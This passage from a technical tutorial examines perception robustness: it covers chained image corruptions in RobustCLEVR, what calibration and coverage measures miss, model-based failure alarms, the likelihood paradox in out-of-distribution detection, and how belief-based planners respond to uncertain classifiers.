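ImageNet-C also applies each corruption separately. Drenkow and Unberath (2023), in *RobustCLEVR*, point out that real corruptions cause one another. In low light, for example, a camera uses a longer exposure, which adds motion blur, or a more sensitive sensor setting, which adds noise. Their benchmark describes these links with a causal graph. Each corruption $i$ has a severity

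$$\gamma_i = f_i(\gamma_{\text{parents}},\,\epsilon_i),$$

which depends on the severities of the corruptions that cause it and on a random term $\epsilon_i$. Severity varies continuously, and graphics software applies the corruptions in the order given by the graph.

Drenkow and Unberath tested six methods that learn to divide a scene into objects without labels, because some researchers had hoped such methods would be naturally robust. Each test used 10,000 scenes of simple objects such as cubes and spheres. The score is the average overlap between the predicted and true object regions, as a percentage of their combined area. The table shows results for two of the methods, both trained on clean images and tested with corruption severities drawn from uniform distributions.

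| Test images | SPAIR | GNM |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 73.0 | 61.0 |
| White noise | 72.1 | 58.0 |
| Clouds | 57.9 | 35.4 |
| Motion blur | 47.0 | 40.1 |
| Lens distortion | 39.6 | 43.1 |
| Gamma (altered brightness curve) | 25.2 | 45.5 |
| Chain of seven corruptions | 37.0 | 44.7 |

SPAIR scores 12 points higher than the other model on clean images but almost 8 points lower after the full chain. A designer who chose between them using clean or noisy images would pick the wrong one for a camera with exposure problems. The full chain hurt SPAIR less than gamma alone did, probably because the chain's rules for drawing severities produced milder changes in gamma.

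The distribution of severities also affects the scores. Drenkow and Unberath replaced the uniform distributions with half-normal ones, which favour mild corruption but have a long tail. SPAIR's score rose from 25.2 to 30.9 for gamma but fell from 39.6 to 23.6 for lens distortion, a drop they attribute to the tail. An average over severities therefore means little unless the tester reports how often each severity occurred.

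In their last experiment, they trained each method once on clean images and once on a set in which each corruption affected 1% of the images. They conclude that including corrupted images generally made the methods less robust, but the evidence is weak. Training on the corrupted set lowered IODINE's score from 64.7 to 28.8 even on clean test images, so something had gone wrong with the training as a whole. SPACE, trained on clean images both times, scored 51 in the earlier experiments and 12 in this one. With one training run per condition, variation between runs could account for most of the differences. SPAIR gives the clearest comparison because its clean score hardly changed (71.6 and 70.8). Its gamma score rose from 29.0 to 62.4, which suggests that even rare corrupted examples can help.

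### What each measure misses

Overlap scores don't measure whether a program's uncertainty is higher when its errors are larger. The next example compares three programs that give the same distance estimates with different uncertainties. The errors have a standard deviation of 5 cm in the 90% of frames where the air is clear, and 50 cm in the 10% with fog. Coverage is the fraction of true distances that fall within the stated 90% intervals. The log-likelihood is averaged per frame, with distances in metres.

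| Stated standard deviation | Root-mean-square error | Coverage, all frames | Coverage, fog only | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.05 cm in every frame | 16.5 cm | 90% | 18% | −1.01 |
| 16.5 cm in every frame | 16.5 cm | 94% | 41% | 0.38 |
| 5 cm in clear air, 50 cm in fog | 16.5 cm | 90% | 90% | 1.35 |

The error is the same for all three programs because it ignores their stated uncertainty. The first program has perfect coverage overall, but its intervals miss the true distance in more than four out of five foggy frames. Coverage therefore has to be measured separately for each corruption and severity, with enough data for each. With 100 independent frames, the standard error of a measured coverage of 90% is three percentage points, so the test can't reliably distinguish 90% from 85%. Consecutive video frames provide even less information because their errors are correlated.

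Held-out log-likelihood, computed on data not used for fitting, ranks the three programs correctly. But it combines accuracy and uncertainty in one number, and a few frames can dominate it. Under a Gaussian with a noise scale of 5 cm, a single error of 3 m lowers the average over 1,000 frames by 1.8. The comparison also requires proper densities in the same units, so it can't include losses that level off, such as Geman–McClure.

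Calibration extends the coverage test to all stated probabilities. Of the readings to which the program assigns an 80% probability of being clutter, about 80% should be clutter. A program can be well calibrated and still useless, for example if it ignores its sensor and always reports the average distance with the correct spread. A test report should therefore include the width of the intervals as well as their coverage.

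### Alarms that don't need the true answer

The true distance is unknown in use, so none of these measures can be computed. A generative model can still compare its predictions with the sensor data.

#### Residual checks

The simplest check is to divide each residual by the noise scale, square the results and add them up. For five good readings and one estimated distance, the sum should average 4 and exceed 18.5 only once in 1,000 times. With the wall data and the plain Gaussian estimate of 2.602 m, the sum is 2,876. The Gaussian program understated its uncertainty, but it already had all the information needed to detect the failure.

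A robust program should run this check on the unweighted residuals, because weighting leaves the suspicious readings with almost no influence. The check also needs the nominal noise scale. If the program infers the scale from the same readings, the scale grows to match the residuals and they look normal. In that case, the program should raise the alarm when the inferred scale leaves its usual range.

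#### Posterior predictive checks

A posterior predictive check tests whether the fitted model could have produced the data. The program draws a scene and noise parameters from the posterior, simulates a new set of readings, and computes a summary of them. It repeats this many times and raises an alarm if the summary of the real data is more extreme than almost all the simulated ones.

The choice of summary determines what the check can detect. For example, a Gaussian model can infer its noise scale from the five wall readings, with a flat prior on the distance and a log-uniform prior on the scale. If the summary is the standard deviation of the readings, about half of the simulated sets exceed the real value, and the model passes. If the summary is the largest deviation from the average, divided by the standard deviation, only about three simulated sets in a million are as extreme as the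 real one, and the model fails. The inferred scale fits the overall spread of the readings, but the model almost never produces four readings close together and one far away.

These checks tend to be lenient because they test the model on the same readings used to fit it. Predicting each reading from the others is stricter but takes more computation.

#### A rising outlier probability

If a model infers its outlier probability, that probability can serve as another alarm. For example, a lidar might have 100 beams, scan ten times per second, and normally return 5% outliers. If the outliers are independent, a scan contains 13 or more about once a minute. With a uniform prior, 13 outliers give an inferred outlier probability of roughly 0.14. If the alarm requires two such scans in a row, false alarms fall to about one every 13 hours. When rain raises the outlier rate to 20%, the first two scans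 have a 95% chance of triggering the alarm.

Detecting slow changes requires averaging over a longer period. A dirty lens that raises the rate to 6% would take about 35 minutes on average to trigger this alarm, but the rate averaged over ten seconds would be 4.6 standard deviations above normal.

Real outliers are rarely independent. A pedestrian who blocks 15 neighbouring beams for a second would set off the alarm even though nothing is wrong with the sensor. The alarm threshold should therefore come from recordings of ordinary operation. A high outlier probability also doesn't show whether the sensor is faulty or the scene model is missing an object.

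All three alarms depend on a mismatch between the data and the model's best explanation. If fog lengthens every lidar reading by the same 60 cm, a wall 60 cm farther away fits the readings perfectly. The "billboard" corruption from the section on unknown corruptions also leaves no residual. A discriminative network has no input residual, so some designers add a separate model that scores how familiar the network's inputs are.

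### Why a high likelihood does not mean a familiar input

When a generative model is trained on familiar images, a new image with a very high likelihood can be just as unfamiliar as one with a low likelihood. An alarm that triggers only on low likelihoods can therefore miss unfamiliar images.

A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers. Suppose familiar images follow a standard Gaussian in that many dimensions, and the model knows this distribution exactly. The log-density of an image $x$ is

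$$\log p(x) = -\tfrac12\|x\|^2 - \tfrac{3072}{2}\log 2\pi.$$

The squared length $\|x\|^2$ of a typical sample is close to 3,072, because each coordinate contributes 1 on average. The all-zero vector, a completely plain image, has the highest density of any image, with a log-density about 1,536 nats (natural-log units) above that of a typical sample. Yet the model would almost never produce anything like it, because there is so little volume near zero that almost all the probability lies farther out. The chance that a sample has at most half the usual squared length is below $10^{-128}$.

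A two-sided alarm, often called a typicality test, also rejects likelihoods that are too high. The log-density of familiar images has a standard deviation of about 39 nats. The test rejects the all-zero vector, whose log-density is 39 standard deviations above the average. But it accepts a vector whose 3,072 entries all equal 1, which is also a completely plain image, because its log-density is exactly average.

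### The likelihood paradox in trained models

In 2019, Eric Nalisnick and colleagues showed that trained models have this problem too. They used normalizing flows, networks that reversibly transform an image into Gaussian noise, which allows its exact density to be computed. A flow trained on CIFAR-10 gave higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset than to CIFAR-10 images.

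Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, measure the effect with the AUROC, the probability that a random familiar image gets a higher score than a random unfamiliar one. Random guessing gives 0.5. Their flow scored 0.026 on this pair of datasets, so it gave the unfamiliar image the higher score about 97% of the time. When they swapped the familiar and unfamiliar datasets, the AUROC was 0.997.

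They explain the asymmetry with a formula that Anthony Caterini and Gabriel Loaiza-Ganem published in 2022. If $P$ is the distribution of familiar images, $Q$ that of unfamiliar ones, and $p_\theta$ the model, then

$$\mathbb E_P[\log p_\theta]-\mathbb E_Q[\log p_\theta] = \mathrm{KL}(Q\|p_\theta)-\mathrm{KL}(P\|p_\theta)+H(Q)-H(P).$$

The entropy $H$ measures how varied and detailed the images are. The first term on the right raises the familiar images' relative score because the model fits $Q$ badly, but the entropy difference can outweigh it if the unfamiliar images are much simpler. If $P$ is a standard Gaussian, the model fits it perfectly, and $Q$ is a Gaussian with the same mean and a tenth of the standard deviation, the first term is 1.81 nats per dimension and the entropy difference is −2.30. The unfamiliar images then score 0.50 nats higher per dimension, or about 1,520 nats higher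 for a 32 × 32 colour image.

This is a serious weakness for outdoor perception, because fog and blur remove detail. The alarm may therefore score a corrupted photograph as closer to the training data than a clear one.

#### Correcting for brightness and contrast

*Robust outlier detection by de-biasing VAE likelihoods* studies the same problem in variational autoencoders and attributes part of the bias to the distribution these models use for pixel values. One common choice, the continuous Bernoulli, gives a density of 1 to a perfectly reconstructed mid-grey pixel and 3.7 to a perfectly reconstructed pixel at 10% brightness. If two 32 × 32 grey-scale images consist entirely of one or the other kind of pixel, the log-likelihood of the darker image is about 1,330 nats higher.

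Their correction subtracts the log-likelihood that a perfect reconstruction would have received. They also stretch the contrast of every image. If $a$ is the 5th percentile of its pixel values and $b$ the 95th, each pixel $x_i$ becomes

$$\min\!\left(\max\!\left(0,\;\frac{x_i-a}{b-a}\right),\,1\right).$$

For a model trained on photographs of faces, the corrections raised the AUROC on other natural image sets from 0.47–0.79 to 0.85–0.88. A model trained on pictures of clothing had wrongly assigned higher likelihoods to handwritten digits than to clothing, and the corrections separated the two perfectly. The corrections remained weak for models trained on CIFAR-10. Chauhan and colleagues suggest that this is because CIFAR-10 objects appear in many places and poses, while their method works best when objects have a consistent position in the frame.

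Contrast stretching can hide haze from a weather alarm. If haze compresses all brightness values evenly towards grey, stretching restores them exactly. This is a problem only if the perception network receives the original image, because the alarm is then testing a different input from the one the network uses.

#### Adding noise to unfamiliar images

Kim and Yoon instead make unfamiliar images more complex before computing their likelihood:

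1. A network pretrained on ordinary photographs extracts features from the new image.
2. The program finds the highest cosine similarity $\lambda$ between these features and those of the familiar training images.
3. It adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of $0.4\,(1-\lambda)$ to each pixel, so less familiar images receive more noise.
4. The flow computes the likelihood of the noisy image.

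The table compares the AUROC of this method with those of several earlier scores. The complexity score corrects the likelihood for how well the image compresses, and the likelihood ratio compares the flow's likelihood with that of a second model.

| Score | CIFAR-10 vs house numbers | CIFAR-10 vs faces | Clothing vs digits | Digits vs clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain likelihood | 0.026 | 0.635 | 0.880 | 0.979 |
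| Complexity | 0.794 | 0.625 | 0.881 | 0.341 |
| Typicality | 0.934 | 0.378 | 0.207 | 0.006 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.851 | 0.702 | 0.972 | 0.087 |
| Similarity-scaled noise | 0.992 | 0.983 | 0.921 | 1.000 |
| Similarity $\lambda$ alone | 0.995 | 0.989 | 0.945 | 1.000 |

The earlier corrections fix the well-known failure in which a model trained on CIFAR-10 assigns higher likelihood to house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. But when the model is trained on digits and has to detect clothing, they do much worse than the plain likelihood. A designer who tested only CIFAR-10 against house numbers would not notice this.

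The new method works in every column, but the last row suggests that the flow contributes little. On nine of the ten pairs Kim and Yoon tested, the similarity score alone did at least as well. A version that discarded the image and gave the flow only the scaled noise performed about equally well. Kim and Yoon acknowledge this and don't claim to beat the similarity score.

One experiment, meant to show that the flow can contribute, replaced the similarities with artificial values that separated the datasets only moderately, with an AUROC of about 0.76. The combined method reached between 0.78 and 0.82. But the plain likelihood had reached at least 0.995 on the same three dataset pairs, so the added noise removed most of the flow's ability to tell the datasets apart.

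For a camera alarm, similarity in a pretrained feature space is therefore the simpler choice, but it can miss a fault that matters for measuring distance if the features are insensitive to that fault. In a test with 15 corruptions of handwritten digits, the combined method matched or beat similarity on corruptions that substantially changed the entropy, while similarity was better on geometric changes.

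### Scoring the input together with the prediction

An input can be unfamiliar without affecting the answer, and a familiar-looking input can still be difficult. Raonic, Mishra and Lanthaler (2026), in *Towards a Certificate of Trust*, therefore score the input $x$ together with the network's prediction $\hat y$:

$$\log p(x,\hat y) = \log p(x) + \log p(\hat y\mid x).$$

The second term is low if the prediction doesn't match the input the way correct answers did in the training data. A diffusion model trained on pairs of inputs and correct answers estimates the joint density. Training it doesn't require the prediction network, so the same diffusion model can check several networks.

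The justification is that if the average error on familiar data is small, large errors must be rare there, so they should occur mostly where the joint density is low. Raonic and colleagues call their derivation heuristic, and one step assumes that the density never exceeds 1, although a density can.

The tests covered simulated waves and fluids, humidity forecasts and brain scans. In the hardest fluid test, the likelihood of the input alone did not correlate with the prediction error, and it was highest for a dataset on which the network made large errors. The joint likelihood separated large errors from small ones with an AUROC of 0.992, compared with 0.886 to 0.918 for four other scores computed from the same diffusion model. On the brain scans, the joint likelihood's AUROC was only 0.808. For humidity, a network trained on South America made its largest errors in Africa and Asia, and the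 alarm rejected every sample from both.

The program sets its alarm threshold using the scores of 32 examples from the training distribution. It rejects any new input whose score is more than 1.5 standard deviations below their median. If the scores are roughly Gaussian, this rejects about 7% of ordinary inputs. That may be acceptable for a weather forecast, but a camera that takes ten pictures per second would raise a false alarm about every 1.5 seconds. Such a system needs to use a stricter threshold or require several low scores in a row before raising an alarm.

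The entropy formula applies to pairs of inputs and predictions as well as to single images, so a foggy photograph with a smooth, plausible depth map could still get a high joint likelihood. These experiments didn't test damaged photographs with a depth network.

### What the system does after an alarm

An alarm is useful only if the system has a safer way to continue. Schäfers, Krale and colleagues (2026), in *Perception-Based Beliefs for POMDPs with Visual Observations*, study planners that keep a belief, meaning a probability for each possible state of the world. One example is a car that must decide whether a traffic light is green. Let $\bar b(s)$ be the probability of state $s$ predicted from earlier images and the car's own actions, and $f(s\mid x)$ the classifier's probability given the new image. The new belief is

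$$b(s)\;\propto\;f(s\mid x)\,\bar b(s).$$

The program uses the classifier's output as a likelihood. This is exact only if the output is the correct posterior under a uniform prior over the states. If most of the training images showed green lights, the program would first have to divide the output for each state by that state's share of the training images.

Schäfers and colleagues compare two responses to an uncertain classifier. The threshold rule ignores the image if the uncertainty $u$ exceeds a limit, so the belief stays at $\bar b$ except for evidence from other sensors. The weighted rule replaces the classifier's output with

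$$u\,\frac1K + (1-u)\,f(s\mid x),$$

where $K$ is the number of states, and ignores the image completely if $u$ is 0.5 or more. Suppose the light can only be red or green, the car's prediction gives green a probability of 30%, and the classifier gives it 95%. The ordinary update raises the probability of green to 89%. With an uncertainty of 0.4, the weighted rule raises it to 59%, and the threshold rule, with the paper's usual limit of 0.1, leaves it at 30%.

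The table gives the average reward in two simulated tasks with clean images. In the second, a robot navigates a grid by recognising photographs of flowers.

| Planner | Traffic light | Flower grid |
|---|---|---|
| Always trusts the classifier | −3.57 | 56.6 |
| Threshold rule | −4.47 | 52.3 |
| Weighted rule | −4.11 | 56.5 |
| Ignores all images | −15.4 | 24.3 |
| Knows the true visual state | −3.32 | 57.8 |

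Both rules reduce performance when nothing is wrong, though the weighted rule reduces it less. Schäfers and colleagues then replaced some images with noisy ones that the classifier got right only about 40% of the time. On the flower grid, strict thresholds reduced the reward, apparently because an uncertain classifier could still narrow the choice to a few flowers. In the traffic-light task, strict thresholds helped when many images were noisy, but all versions lost more of their reward than in the other tasks. The classifier was often wrong with high confidence on these noisy images, so its uncertainty stayed too low to trigger the alarm.

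Neither rule protects against a classifier that is confidently wrong. If it gives green 99.9% and reports almost no uncertainty, a single image moves the belief from 30% to 99.8%. Repeated images strengthen this effect because the update treats their errors as independent. Three images with the same raindrop, each giving green 95%, multiply the odds by 6,859. A safer system would limit how far one camera can move the belief and trigger its alarm using something other than the classifier's own output, such as feature similarity or a second sensor. The planners in these tests were also prepared with images containing the same noise, at the same rate, as the test images, so the results don't show how they would respond to a corruption missing from their preparation.

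An alarm that reacts to every unfamiliar image would stop a robot too often, for example when there is a new poster on the wall but the floor is clear. Task-aware generative uncertainty uses a generative model to find several familiar images that the unfamiliar one might correspond to, and the task network processes each of them. If the poster is the only unusual feature, the network's outputs agree and the robot can continue. If glare hides the floor, some of the familiar images may show an obstacle and others a clear path, so the outputs differ and the robot should slow down. However, the generative model may replace an unfamiliar obstacle with clear floor in every image, and the outputs would then agree even though the robot was about to hit something. The robot therefore still needs a separate check for unexplained objects, such as the one that produced the repeated 1.20 m readings in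 the section on clutter.

Ignoring a sensor also works only temporarily, because the prediction becomes less certain with every step. The tracker in the earlier example had a standard deviation of 4.5 cm after a good reading and added a process variance of 0.008 m² per step. Without new readings, its standard deviation is 18 cm after four steps and 20.5 cm after five. If the robot's current speed requires a standard deviation of at most 20 cm, it can continue for four steps after the alarm. By the fifth, it must have slowed down, stopped or found another source of evidence.
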